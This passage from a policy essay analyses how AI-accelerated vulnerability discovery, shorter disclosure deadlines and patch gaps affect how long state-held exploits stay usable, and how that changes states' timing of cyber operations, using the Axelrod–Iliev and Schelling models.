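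Windows, Chrome and the main phone systems all belong to companies that can do this, so their flaws are probably fixed much sooner after discovery than Glasswing's totals imply. Exploits for these products are among the most valuable a state can hold. An exploit for a small open-source component may stay usable for longer, because the component's maintainers may have a hundred other reports to read first.

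### Shorter deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw cannot force the software company to patch it, but can set a date for making it public. Since 2021 Project Zero had followed a rule called "90+30". Companies had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing details so that users could install the patch.

In November 2026, Project Zero replaced this with a simpler rule (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich argues that AI has made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same bug. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

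Anthropic made a similar change three days later. For reports from 1 January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic explains that the old norms assumed rediscovery was unlikely, and that it now sees more rediscovery. It gives no rate, so this is weaker support for the first premise than a measurement would be, though few organisations are better placed to notice.

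Suppose an analyst reports the flaw in the invented gateway from the first section, the maker takes all the time allowed to release a patch, and the ministry installs it three weeks later. The command's secret exploit would keep working for 111 days after the report under a 90-day deadline and 51 days under a 30-day deadline. If the ministry installs patches only once a year, the exploit could last up to 455 days under the longer deadline and 395 under the shorter one. Shorter deadlines therefore make a large difference only when the target updates promptly.

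Deadlines can also backfire. Project Zero asked the makers it reports to most often about a tighter rule. They worried that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, that staff would fix bugs with deadlines before more serious bugs without them, and that some makers would stop trying to meet a date they thought impossible. Silvanovich chose a gradual schedule for these reasons. If a maker misses the deadline, the state's exploit still works, but the flaw is now public, and the target's owner may switch off the affected feature or disconnect the device.

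Both organisations allow more time for flaws that are slow to fix. Anthropic says that flaws in critical infrastructure, or flaws that require a change to a technical standard, cannot always be resolved in 30 or 45 days, and that it will agree a timeline with the maker in these cases. Project Zero has made exceptions for hardware, including Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. These exceptions mostly apply to systems where exploits already stay usable the longest.

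### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has concentrated on the order in which people learn about a flaw. Its plan of October 2026, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarises, grew out of two months of work on flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. It covers critical flaws that reach many products at once:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
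2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A distributor may adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company may write rules that block malicious traffic.
3. The responders tell governments. For PHP these included the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners.
4. Once the plans for the fix and its publication are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
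5. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Early notice shortens the last part of the chain, since operators can prepare before attackers know about the flaw. It also means more people know about the flaw, and OpenAI concedes that even limited details can reveal it. A government that holds an exploit for the same flaw also learns from the third stage that the exploit will soon expire, and perhaps roughly when.

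The security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws in PHP, which a large part of the web runs on. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw along with a second one. One case cannot show how often such overlap occurs, but it is the kind of overlap that the first premise requires.

### What a patch gives away

Anyone who compares a program's code before and after a patch can see roughly where the flaw was. Attackers have done this by hand for decades, but AI has cut the time needed so much that Silvanovich considers zero days between patch and exploit a reasonable, though imperfect, assumption. This is why Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days. Once a patch has revealed a flaw, holding back the description gives users a false sense of secrecy.

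A patch therefore turns a zero-day into an n-day. Cimpanu reported that in May 2026 the makers of Drupal, a system for running websites, patched a flaw on a Wednesday, and attackers were using it by Friday. Sites that had not updated by then were exposed to anyone who could write or copy the exploit.

A state that already held an exploit for such a flaw could keep using it against targets that had not updated, but other attackers could soon exploit the flaw too. The state once had a useful head start, because others needed time to work out the flaw from the patch. That head start is now close to zero. Criminals who break into the same network through the flaw may also attract the investigators the state hoped to avoid.

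The delay between a fix's release and its installation, called the patch gap, often has two parts. Many products include open-source components, and when a component is fixed, the product's maker must first adopt the fix and ship an update, which owners must then install. In 2025 CyberScoop quoted Project Zero's observation that the first part significantly lengthens the life of a flaw. The corrected code may already be public during that time, so attackers can read it before owners have an update to install.

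### Three measures of how fast attackers move

Published figures on the speed of exploitation differ widely, but they can all be right because they measure from different events, use different kinds of average and include different flaws. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, puts the mean time-to-exploit at −7 days. The Zero Day Clock, a website that also tracks time-to-exploit, gives a figure in hours. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

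Mandiant measures the time to exploitation from the release of the patch, so a flaw that attackers used before then gets a negative number. If attackers first used four of ten flaws 40 days before the patch and the other six 15 days after it, the median is 15 days. The mean is −7 days, even though attackers first used most of the flaws after the patch. Adding eleven older flaws that attackers first used 80 days or more after the patch raises the median to at least 80 days, although attackers exploited the first ten just as quickly as before. A sample of recently published flaws also gives a short interval, because the slow attacks on them have not happened yet.

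VulnCheck's figure includes many slow cases because it covers every flaw, whatever its age, that the firm added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in those six months. In May a criminal network began attacking routers through a flaw from 2018, and a case like that counts as an eight-year interval in such a sample.

In the same data, 23.43% of the exploited flaws (about 116 of the 495 in the sample) came under attack on or before the day they were published, down from 28.93% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Roughly 200 came under attack within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, apparently over periods of the same length. If the 200 include the 116, about 60% of the exploited flaws were at least a month old before anyone saw an attack, which fits a median of 80 days.

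All these measures leave out the flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was 1.4%, but that figure seems to include old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to exploit, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. By November, Garrity had tracked 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic and found two under attack. He concludes that frontier models are more likely to help defenders harden software than to help attackers reach flaws first.

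Garrity's evidence supports the first half of premise two, that finders tend to tell the maker, but only for finders who publish. These counts will not include an intelligence service that finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret. Garrity also cautions that signs of exploitation often surface long after disclosure, and that the main AI search programmes began only in April and May. The steady figure of about 200 early attacks therefore describes early 2026 fairly well but is a poor basis for forecasting 2027.

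### Which exploits now expire sooner

The steps can be put together in a simple calculation. Let c be the chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year, r the chance that the finder tells the maker, f the chance that the maker then releases a fix within the year, and u the chance that the target's owner installs it within the year. The chance of losing the exploit in this way is

c × r × f × u

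and persistence, if nothing else threatens the exploit, is 1 minus that product. The table uses invented values and compares a 5% chance of rediscovery with a 50% chance.

| Target | r | f | u | Chance of loss if c is 5% | Chance of loss if c is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser on an office computer | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4% | 41% |
| Open-source component in a network device | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 5% |
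| Industrial controller | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 2% |

The same tenfold rise in rediscovery makes the previously safe browser exploit precarious but leaves the controller exploit almost as durable as before. The calculation leaves out owners who protect themselves without a patch, so it somewhat understates the attacker's losses on well-run networks.

Flaws in phones and browsers stay usable for a relatively short time because the makers search hard for them, fix them quickly and send updates that install themselves within days. Flaws in cloud services may stay usable for even less time, because the provider runs the only copy of the software and can protect every customer with one repair, often without any public notice.

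Makers of industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants, pipelines and factories, release updates far less often than phone makers do, and operators take longer to install them. A plant that runs around the clock may accept changes only during planned shutdowns, and engineers have to check that an update will not disturb the machinery. Some plants patch every quarter, and others never patch equipment whose maker no longer supports it.

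AI could still change this by helping defenders discover flaws. According to Kovacs, Anthropic has started a programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems. More searching will raise the chance that someone finds a given flaw. But unless operators install patches faster, most of the flaws they find will become n-days that stay usable for years. In that case, the holder of a secret exploit loses exclusivity and perhaps some of the surprise, but can still break in.

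Network gateways and similar devices at the edge of an organisation fall in between. Attackers value them because they face the internet, and 68 of the 495 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's sample were in such devices. CISA now recommends patching within three days when there is evidence of attacks and either the system is exposed to the internet or the potential damage is high. Once a flaw becomes known, exploits will stop working against owners who follow that advice almost as fast as browser exploits do, but many owners won't follow it.

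A single operation can combine long-lived and short-lived exploits. An attacker who wants to shut down a turbine usually has to get through an office computer or a gateway before reaching the controller. The exploit for the controller may work for ten years, while the entry exploit works for a few months. The operation is then possible only while the entry exploit works, unless the attacker has already used it to gain a hidden foothold or can quickly find another way in.

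## When it pays to use a capability now

The fourth premise of the argument for early use is that a state does better to use an exploit sooner, and over smaller matters, if the exploit will expire. But a state that expects its exploit to stop working within a year still has no good reason to use it if nothing it could do with it that year is worth much. Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) gives a short formula for this calculation. It adapts a model from Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) for double agents and broken codes, which also lose their value once an enemy notices them.

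### The price of using a capability

In the model, time passes in steps of a year. At the start of each year the holder learns the stakes, s, which measure how much it would gain by using the capability that year. The stakes are high in a war, moderate if the target has just developed a technology worth stealing, and low in a quiet year. The holder doesn't know the stakes of any later year, but it knows how likely each level is. Axelrod and Iliev's main example works like the roll of a die, with stakes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 equally likely every year. The model also needs these quantities:

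- P and S are persistence and stealth. The capability's chance of still working next year is P if the holder leaves it alone and S if the holder uses it.
- w, the discount rate, is how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.
- T, the threshold, is the lowest stakes at which the holder uses the capability.
- G(T) is the average gain in the years when the holder uses it.
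- V is what the capability is worth today, counting every use it may still allow.

With a threshold of 5, the holder acts only on a 5 or a 6, so it gains 5.5 on average but acts in only one year out of three. With a threshold of 1 it acts every year, for an average of 3.5. The value of the capability is

V = Pr(s≥T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s≥T))wPV

The first part covers years when the stakes reach the threshold. The holder collects the gain and, with chance S, still has the capability next year. The second part covers years when it waits. Solving for V gives

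V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

A simpler rule follows from the same equation. Once the holder has seen this year's stakes, using the capability is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV. Using it is at least as good when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the capability. Using it lowers its chance of surviving the year by P − S, and V is what the holder would lose if it did not survive.

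The formula reproduces a value in Axelrod and Iliev's table. With P at 0.8, S at 0.4 and a threshold of 3, the holder acts in four years out of six and gains an average of 4.5 each time, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24, or 0.52, which makes V 5.77, as in the table. Using the capability gives up 0.36 × 5.77, or 2.08, in expected future value, so the holder should act when the stakes are 3 but not when they are 2. The choice is close, because a threshold of 2 would give a V of 5.75.

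### Why stealth and persistence have opposite effects

Persistence and stealth both make a capability more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. Higher persistence gives the holder more to lose by using the capability, so the threshold for use rises. When Axelrod and Iliev assume that use halves the chance of survival, the best threshold rises from 1 at a persistence of 0.1 to 4 at a persistence of 1. Higher stealth makes the capability more likely to survive use, so the threshold falls. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 at a stealth of 0.4 or lower, 2 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.7.

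If stealth equals persistence, using a capability adds no risk of losing it, so the holder should act whenever it has anything to gain. A spy who quietly copies files from a careless target is close to this position, while a command that plans to wipe a ministry's disks would probably lose the capability by using it.

AI could therefore raise or lower the threshold for using a capability. Faster rediscovery lowers P, which lowers the threshold. If defenders also use AI to notice intrusions sooner, S falls, and the holder has more reason to save the capability for something important.

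### What a shorter life does to the threshold

The formula from the second section, P = e^(−1/L), converts an average life of L years into persistence, P. The table keeps Axelrod and Iliev's assumptions that w is 0.9 and S is half of P. It also includes a second set of stakes, which they use to represent international politics, where the most important events matter far more than typical ones. In that set, the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

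| Average life | P | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 6 | V | Best threshold, stakes doubling to 32 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.87 | 3 | 6.24 | 16 | 22.8 |
| 3.5 years | 0.75 | 2 | 5.51 | 8 | 18.9 |
| 1 year | 0.37 | 1 | 4.19 | 4 | 12.8 |
| Half a year | 0.14 | 1 | 3.73 | 1 | 11.2 |

The fourth premise holds in both columns. With evenly spaced stakes, the threshold reaches its minimum when the average exploit life falls to one year, and halving that life again has no effect. With doubling stakes, a holder that used to act only on the two highest of the six outcomes acts on four when the average life is one year and on all six when it is half a year.

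The result does not depend much on the assumption that use halves the chance of survival. Hall and Rowe thought that weapons built for a dramatic effect on one target would often work only once, which corresponds to a stealth of zero. With a stealth of zero, the thresholds for average lives of 6.9 years, one year and half a year are 4, 2 and 1 if the stakes are evenly spaced, and 16, 4 and 2 if they double at each step.

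However, a holder that ignored the change would lose little. If exploits last a year and the holder keeps its old threshold of 16, the capability is worth 11.0 instead of 12.8, a loss of 14%. With evenly spaced stakes, the loss from keeping the old threshold of 3 is 8%. A government with other reasons for restraint, such as legal limits or fear of a public quarrel, could easily accept a loss of that size.

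### Saving an exploit for a war

The possibility of rare, very high stakes favours waiting, because one use on such an occasion can be worth more than many small uses. The doubling die example understates this effect, since its highest outcome comes up as often as once every six years on average.

Suppose a state expects a war about once in twenty years and has an exploit that would be worth 1 in an ordinary year and 100 in a war. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, using it in an ordinary year sacrifices about 8 in expected future value, so the state should save it for a war. If exploits last one year on average, the expected loss falls to about 1.2. The state should still wait, even though the chance that a war comes while the exploit works is only about 8%. It should use exploits in ordinary years only if they last less than roughly ten and a half months on average.

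Even at the old lifespan, 72% of the exploits that such a state saves would expire before a war came. Losing most of a stock unused is therefore not a sign of bad judgement. A shorter lifespan also puts little pressure on states to use the capabilities they most want to keep for a war, unless the lifespan becomes very short. The pressure is strongest for exploits with moderately important uses, where next year's opportunity will probably be no better than this year's.

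### A prediction about prices

In 2014, long before AI was searching for flaws, Axelrod and Iliev expected more searching to have these effects. The market in zero-days was growing, with software makers paying rewards for flaws and governments buying exploits. They argued that as people put more effort into finding flaws, someone is more likely to rediscover a given one, so its persistence falls. That lowers the threshold for using the capability, and holders use it sooner. The price also falls, because supply grows and each exploit is worth less to its buyer.

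d'Antoine's account of the half-day matches the prediction about haste. On price she expects volatility, with the market for half-days swinging quickly between glut and shortage depending on the product and on which open models lead at the time.

Published prices for exploits have not fallen. Axelrod and Iliev cited reports that the best exploits could sell for over $100,000. A decade later, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, the exploit buyer Crowdfense was publicly offering $7 million for a full iPhone attack, $5 million for an Android one, and $9 million for one that takes over a phone through a text message. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek cites a $9 million price as a sign that finding flaws is not becoming a commodity. His company, AISLE, sells AI tools that find and fix flaws.

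These figures are weak evidence either way. The $9 million offer dates from 2024, before AI was finding large numbers of flaws. Such buyers also pay for a complete, working chain of exploits, so a rising price may mean that software makers have made chains harder to build. The model also implies a loss in value that growing demand could easily offset. In the table, cutting an exploit's life from 6.9 years to one reduces its value by 33% with evenly spaced stakes and 44% with doubling ones.

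### A holder who can replace what it loses

Axelrod and Iliev assume that a lost capability is gone for good, but a state with good researchers and AI tools can often find another. Their model needs only a small extension to include this. Let r now stand for the chance that the holder has an equivalent replacement by the following year. The chance of having a working capability after a year of waiting rises from P to P + r(1 − P), and the chance after using it rises from S to S + r(1 − S). The gap between the two, which determines the price of use, shrinks from P − S to

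(1 − r)(P − S)

When P is 0.8, S is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the two chances become 0.9 and 0.7, and the gap between them falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The value of the capability rises from 5.77 to 9.80, the expected loss from using it falls from 2.08 to 1.76, and the best threshold falls from 3 to 2.

The holder therefore uses its capabilities more freely but has less reason to hurry. A year of waiting leaves it without a working exploit 20% of the time if there is no replacement, but only 10% of the time with replacement. If r were 1, the holder would act whenever it had something to gain and would not care whether any particular exploit expired.

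A state may thus use exploits in small disputes either because each will soon be worthless or because it has plenty. An outside observer would see the same frequent attacks in both cases, but only the first state is under pressure to use its exploits before they expire. Slowing the rate at which exploits expire would make that state more patient but would have little effect on the second.

AI raises r as well as lowering P. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, describes a test of widely available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. A state could replace a lost flaw at that price, although it would still have to build a working attack, and anyone else could find the same flaw just as cheaply.

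### Inputs that nobody can measure

Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist, complained on a University of Kent blog that users of Axelrod and Iliev's model must guess some probabilities and measure things that cannot be measured, including the effect of an attack. He pointed out that Axelrod and Iliev never assign values to the variables or use the formula in their historical cases, which include Stuxnet. He still found the concepts useful, since it makes sense to talk about stealth or persistence going up or down. Woodward of the University of Surrey, quoted in The Conversation, praises the model for fitting past attacks, but a good fit is easy to achieve when nobody has put numbers on the inputs.

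A rough estimate of average life is sometimes enough to set the threshold. With evenly spaced stakes and S at half of P, the best threshold is 3 for any average life between about 4 and 20 years, 2 between about 1.4 and 4 years, and 1 below that. RAND's 95% confidence interval for the average life, 5.4 to 8.8 years, falls entirely within the first range, so a better measurement of pre-AI persistence would not change the threshold. Axelrod and Iliev assumed a higher persistence, which gives a threshold of 4. They cited a finding that only 3% to 5% of flaws in Chrome and Firefox were rediscovered over three years and concluded that P was close to 1.

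Estimating the stakes is a more serious difficulty. Whether an exploit that will last a year is worth saving depends on whether the holder expects a war once in twenty years or once in two hundred, and on how much more the exploit would achieve in a war than now. No data can settle this, and two officials in the same agency could reasonably disagree. The model supports the claim that a shorter life lowers the threshold for using an exploit, but an outsider cannot use the model to determine how low a particular government's threshold is.

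Boiten raised a separate objection in The Conversation, that the model ignores how Stuxnet relied on four vulnerabilities and would have been stopped by a fix for any one of them. But Axelrod and Iliev cite the four exploits as a reason to expect low persistence. The formula can account for them if P is the chance that the whole operation still works. If four exploits each last 6.9 years on average and fail independently, the operation lasts about 1.7 years, which lowers the threshold from 3 to 2. If each lasts only a year, the operation lasts three months. However, the holder can repair the operation by replacing only the part that failed, so r may be higher for a chain than for a single exploit.

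### Losses, and another formula

In the dice examples the lowest stakes are 1, so every use brings some benefit. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that this leaves out losses, such as the damage to US-German relations after the alleged tapping of Chancellor Merkel's phone. They warn that the model may encourage states to use cyber weapons "early and often". They also consider the stakes too vaguely defined, since politicians in a polarised setting treat every situation as high-stakes.

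The omission matters a good deal but is easy to repair. If each use loses the holder 3 through retaliation, diplomatic trouble or bad precedent, and this is subtracted from the doubling stakes, the threshold falls from 16 to 8 to 4 as the average life falls from 6.9 years to one year to half a year. Without the subtraction, it falls from 16 to 4 to 1. Expiry can reduce the value lost by using up a capability to almost nothing, but not below zero, so an attack whose other losses exceed its gains is a bad idea however soon the exploit will expire.

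Paulson and Griffin replace the threshold with a date. They drop the stakes, let the gain G(t) and the loss L(t) vary over time, with losses as negative numbers, and look for the year τ in which deployment is worth most. The value of deploying in year τ is

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t (G(t)S^(t−τ) + L(t)(1 − S^(t−τ)))

where the sum covers every year t after τ. The first term is the gain in the year of deployment, reduced by the chance that the weapon expires first. In each later year the attacker either still has its secret foothold and gains, or has been discovered and loses. For later gains that are not yet known, the formula uses their expected value.

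Paulson and Griffin prove that when the gains and losses are constant or shrink at a steady rate, the holder should deploy the weapon immediately if the immediate gain outweighs the net loss that follows, and otherwise never. Persistence does not appear in that condition, so a shorter life would not change the decision. Axelrod and Iliev similarly found that a criminal selling stolen card numbers, for whom the stakes are always about the same, should use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible. Expiry affects timing only if a better opportunity may come later.

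Paulson and Griffin also simulate gains that rise or fall at random by a fixed amount each period. In 10,000 runs of ten periods, the best time to deploy was usually the last period if that amount was small and one of the first if it was large. They conclude that uncertainty about future gains can explain early use. However, they chose the best date for each run after seeing the whole run, which no one holding a real capability can do.

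One of their simulations counts directly against the fourth premise. With a starting gain of 5, a loss of 1 and a stealth of 0.5, they cut persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 and found that immediate deployment was still almost never best. They infer that even a drastic fall in persistence would not explain early use in such a case.

The result seems to come from how their formula treats persistence (P). P reduces only the gain in the year of deployment, so a weapon that expired before anyone used it would still produce gains and losses in later years. If P reduces the later terms as well, the formula supports the premise. With the same inputs and a persistence of 0.2, immediate deployment is best in every run. With a persistence of 0.8, waiting is better whenever the gain rises in the first period.

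### Stakes that depend on last year's

Axelrod and Iliev assume that this year's stakes don't help predict next year's. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic over short intervals. Axelrod noted in 1979 that a single threshold need not be the best rule when one period's stakes depend on the previous period's.

Suppose the stakes are 1 in a calm year and 10 in a crisis, with a 5% chance that a calm year leads to a crisis and a 70% chance that a crisis continues into the next year. Using an exploit with an average life of 6.9 years is then worthwhile only if the gain exceeds about 4.1 in a crisis or 1.05 in a calm year. The calm-year threshold is lower because a capability saved during a long calm will probably face another calm year. Since the gain in a calm year is 1, the holder narrowly prefers to wait. If the average life is one year, the calm-year threshold falls to 0.3,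 and the holder uses the exploit. Axelrod similarly argued that a state expecting a long peace has an incentive to use a means of surprise now, for instance to influence its rival's defence spending.

The length of a period matters too. An exploit with an average life of half a year is very short-lived by historical standards, yet its chance of expiring in any given week is only about 4%. A government that holds off from Monday until talks on Friday therefore loses almost nothing. Ordinary rediscovery takes effect over months, so it lowers the threshold for use in peacetime but adds little urgency in a crisis. The exception is a holder that knows a fix is coming, perhaps because it was among the governments that received early notice. In the week the fix is released, persistence is close to zero against targets that update at once.

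### A target that does not react

The target in Axelrod and Iliev's model cannot respond to the holder's restraint. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who holds back from acting on stolen information to seem ignorant. The target then acts on its own information more openly, which makes the stolen information more tempting to use, until the spy uses it and reveals the theft. When waiting increases the gain from acting later, saving a capability may be worth more than the dice examples suggest.

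Axelrod and Iliev leave for later work the case where both sides hold capabilities and can attack each other. Waiting can be dangerous when a rival is searching the same software. In *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012), a player who delays gains a more powerful weapon but risks that the opponent will find the same flaw and make the weapon useless.

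## From early use to first use between rivals

The fifth premise is that expiring capabilities push rival states to act before each other. A holder can feel pressure to use a capability before it expires even if its target never reacts, as in the last section, or has no cyber forces. But first-use pressure requires a rival that might strike first or spoil the capability.

Both differ from escalation to armed conflict. The researcher Martin Libicki treats escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold one of the participants considers significant. Intensification within cyberspace is usually less serious than a move to lethal weapons. Two states could hurry to steal each other's files without coming close to war, and a state under no time pressure could start a war through a badly judged act of sabotage. Cyberattacks have rarely led to armed conflict,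 but that does not settle whether states hurry to go first.

### The fear of being struck first

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), by the economist Thomas Schelling, analyses how rivals can frighten each other into attacking. Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other until two rational rivals attacked, though neither wanted to.

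He gave each outcome a value. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0. If h is below 1, both sides prefer peace. Let q be the chance that the other side attacks anyway, through a mistake, an irrational decision or a preference that its rival has misjudged. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) − qh, and attacking is worth (1 − q)h, so waiting is better as long as

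q < 1 − h

If h is 0.5, a state can tolerate up to a 50% chance that its rival will attack.

Schelling found that the fears do not multiply as long as both sides know both values of q. If both values are below the limit, neither side has a reason to attack in self-defence, and each knows this about the other, so both hold back. If one value is even slightly above the limit, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too.

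Rivals' fears of attack build on each other when warning systems are imperfect. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss an attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and trigger retaliation against a rival that has not attacked. A worried state makes its system more sensitive, which puts its rival in more danger, so the rival may do the same.

### A small game with expiring capabilities

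In Schelling's model, peace is worth the same however long it lasts. This changes when cyber capabilities expire, because a state that holds back has fewer left to use each year. A small game with invented numbers illustrates the effect.

Two rival states each hold one capability. Using it now gains 10 but brings retaliation that costs 7, which leaves 3. There is a 0.5 chance of a later conflict between them, in which the capability would gain the full 10. Retaliation costs nothing extra in that case, because the two sides would be fighting anyway. If P is the chance that the capability still works when the conflict comes, waiting is worth

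0.5 × P × 10

This is 4.5 if P is 0.9, so the state should wait, and 1 if P is 0.2, so it should use the capability now.

Now suppose that the rival spoils half of the waiting state's capability by going first. At a P of 0.9, waiting is then worth 2.25, less than the 3 from using the capability now. If each state expects the other to wait, both wait and get 4.5. If each expects the other to go first, both act and get 3, so either expectation is self-fulfilling.

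If q is the chance that the rival goes first, waiting is worth 5P(1 − q/2), so it is better than acting when q is below 2(1 − 0.6/P). The table is for a conflict a year from now and uses the earlier formula to convert average life into P.

| Average life | P | Waiting, if the rival waits | Waiting, if the rival goes first | Highest tolerable chance that the rival goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
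| 9.5 years | 0.90 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 67% |
| 6.9 years | 0.87 | 4.35 | 2.18 | 62% |
| 3.5 years | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 40% |
| 2 years | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 7 months | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Waiting never pays |

When capabilities decay slowly, both sides can hold back, although enough fear can still lead them to act. The faster the decay, the less fear it takes. Below a P of 0.6, each state would act even if its rival were unarmed, so fear makes no difference. First-use pressure therefore affects behaviour in the middle of the table, while use pressure alone explains it in the bottom row.

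The result depends on the assumptions that each state makes one choice, a capability works only once, and neither state can replace it. If a state had more than a one-in-three chance of replacing the capability before the conflict, it would act now even at a P of 0.9. It would act because it had capabilities to spare, as in the last section, rather than out of fear.

The fixed loss from retaliation matters most. If the victim retaliates only half the time, the expected loss falls to 3.5 and using the capability is worth 6.5. Waiting is worth at most 5, so restraint would fail even if capabilities lasted for ever. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a defender that has several possible attackers and only an imperfect signal of which one is guilty. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, which encourages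 the others to attack as well. If AI gives more states the means to attack, each attack will have more suspects, which could weaken restraint even if exploits last as long as before.

### Weapons that a rival cannot see

Schelling's reassuring result requires each side to know how likely the other is to attack. Cyber commands hide their exploits, so a state can only guess how many its rival holds, how long those exploits will keep working and how impatient the rival has become.

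Suppose one state's exploits last 9.5 years on average and its rival's last seven months. The rival gains by acting at once, whatever it expects the first state to do. The first state knows this, so it expects the rival to go first and acts early too, although it could otherwise have waited safely for years. The first state would also act early if it wrongly believed that its rival's exploits were short-lived. A government might form that belief from news reports about AI finding thousands of flaws, even if its rival's exploits used few of them. Such a mistake is probably the most direct way AI could create first-use pressure before it had destroyed many capabilities.

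The seagull problem also applies here. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate if one side discovered the other's hackers in its networks. Armed forces enter networks in advance to prepare for possible attacks, and the victim can't easily tell this preparation from ordinary spying. A government that finds an intruder during a crisis may therefore believe that an attack is near. The article presents this as one possible path to conflict and notes that other researchers have found little evidence of cyber capabilities leading to such conflicts.

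Hidden weapons are harder to make safe. Schelling advises a state to weaken its own capacity for surprise in ways its rival can see. In his example, the tolerable chance of attack rises from 50% to 75% if a surprise attack succeeds only half the time. But a state that claims to have destroyed an exploit cannot prove that it kept no copy. Schelling raises a similar problem with warning systems, since a rival can inspect the equipment but not the instructions for interpreting an alarm.

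### A threat that cannot be shown

When an attack would cost the victim more than the attacker would gain, the two states should be able to bargain instead. Suppose using a capability would be worth 3 to its holder, after accounting for retaliation, and would cost the rival 10. A concession worth between 3 and 10 would leave both better off than an attack. A state with tanks can mass them on the border and then ask for the concession.

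A state with an exploit usually can't do this, according to *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016). A threat detailed enough to convince the rival also reveals what to patch. A state without an exploit could make a vague threat too, so the rival can't distinguish one from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the rival can't credibly promise not to defend itself with what it has learned. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when a warning would have given the US fleet time to disperse. They conclude that cyber capabilities are more useful for winning a conflict than for warning a rival.

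The argument matters more when capabilities expire quickly. A holder who cannot bargain with a durable exploit can still save it for later. If the exploit will stop working within months, the holder has to use it, report it or let it expire. AI may also make bargaining harder, since a rival that learns only which product is vulnerable could direct a model to search that product for the flaw.

Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions. A state with a reputation for skill may deter others without revealing anything specific. A victim of ransomware, which locks a computer until the victim pays, may pay because that is cheaper than repairing the damage. An attacker might also hide a device in hardware that the victim cannot quickly remove, and could then reveal the threat and still carry it out. These exceptions fit Healey's earlier point that patching can take longer than a crisis. The commitment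 problem is therefore worst against targets that patch quickly, and AI discovery also shortens an exploit's life the most against those targets.

If one nuclear power secretly disables part of a rival's system for commanding nuclear weapons, the rival will keep making threats it can no longer carry out. The first state knows this and stands firm, so each side expects the other to back down. Gartzke and Lindsay think this is more dangerous than an attack the rival notices. A rival that learned of the damage might panic, but it might also compromise because it saw that its position had weakened.

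### Calm periods and crises

Cyber operations can also reduce the danger of war, and Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, try to identify the conditions for each effect. They distinguish four mechanisms:

1. *Pressure release.* In relatively peaceful times, cyber operations give leaders something to do short of violence. In June 2019 President Trump cancelled airstrikes on Iran but allowed a cyber operation, and Iran did not respond violently.
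2. *Spark.* Operations that grow bolder over the years may cause a serious crisis, by intention or by mistake.
3. *Pull out the big guns.* In a crisis that began for other reasons, states drop the restraint they showed in calmer times.
4. *Escalation inversion.* Once war seems likely, the apparent advantage of going first turns cyber operations from a way of avoiding violence into a reason to hurry.

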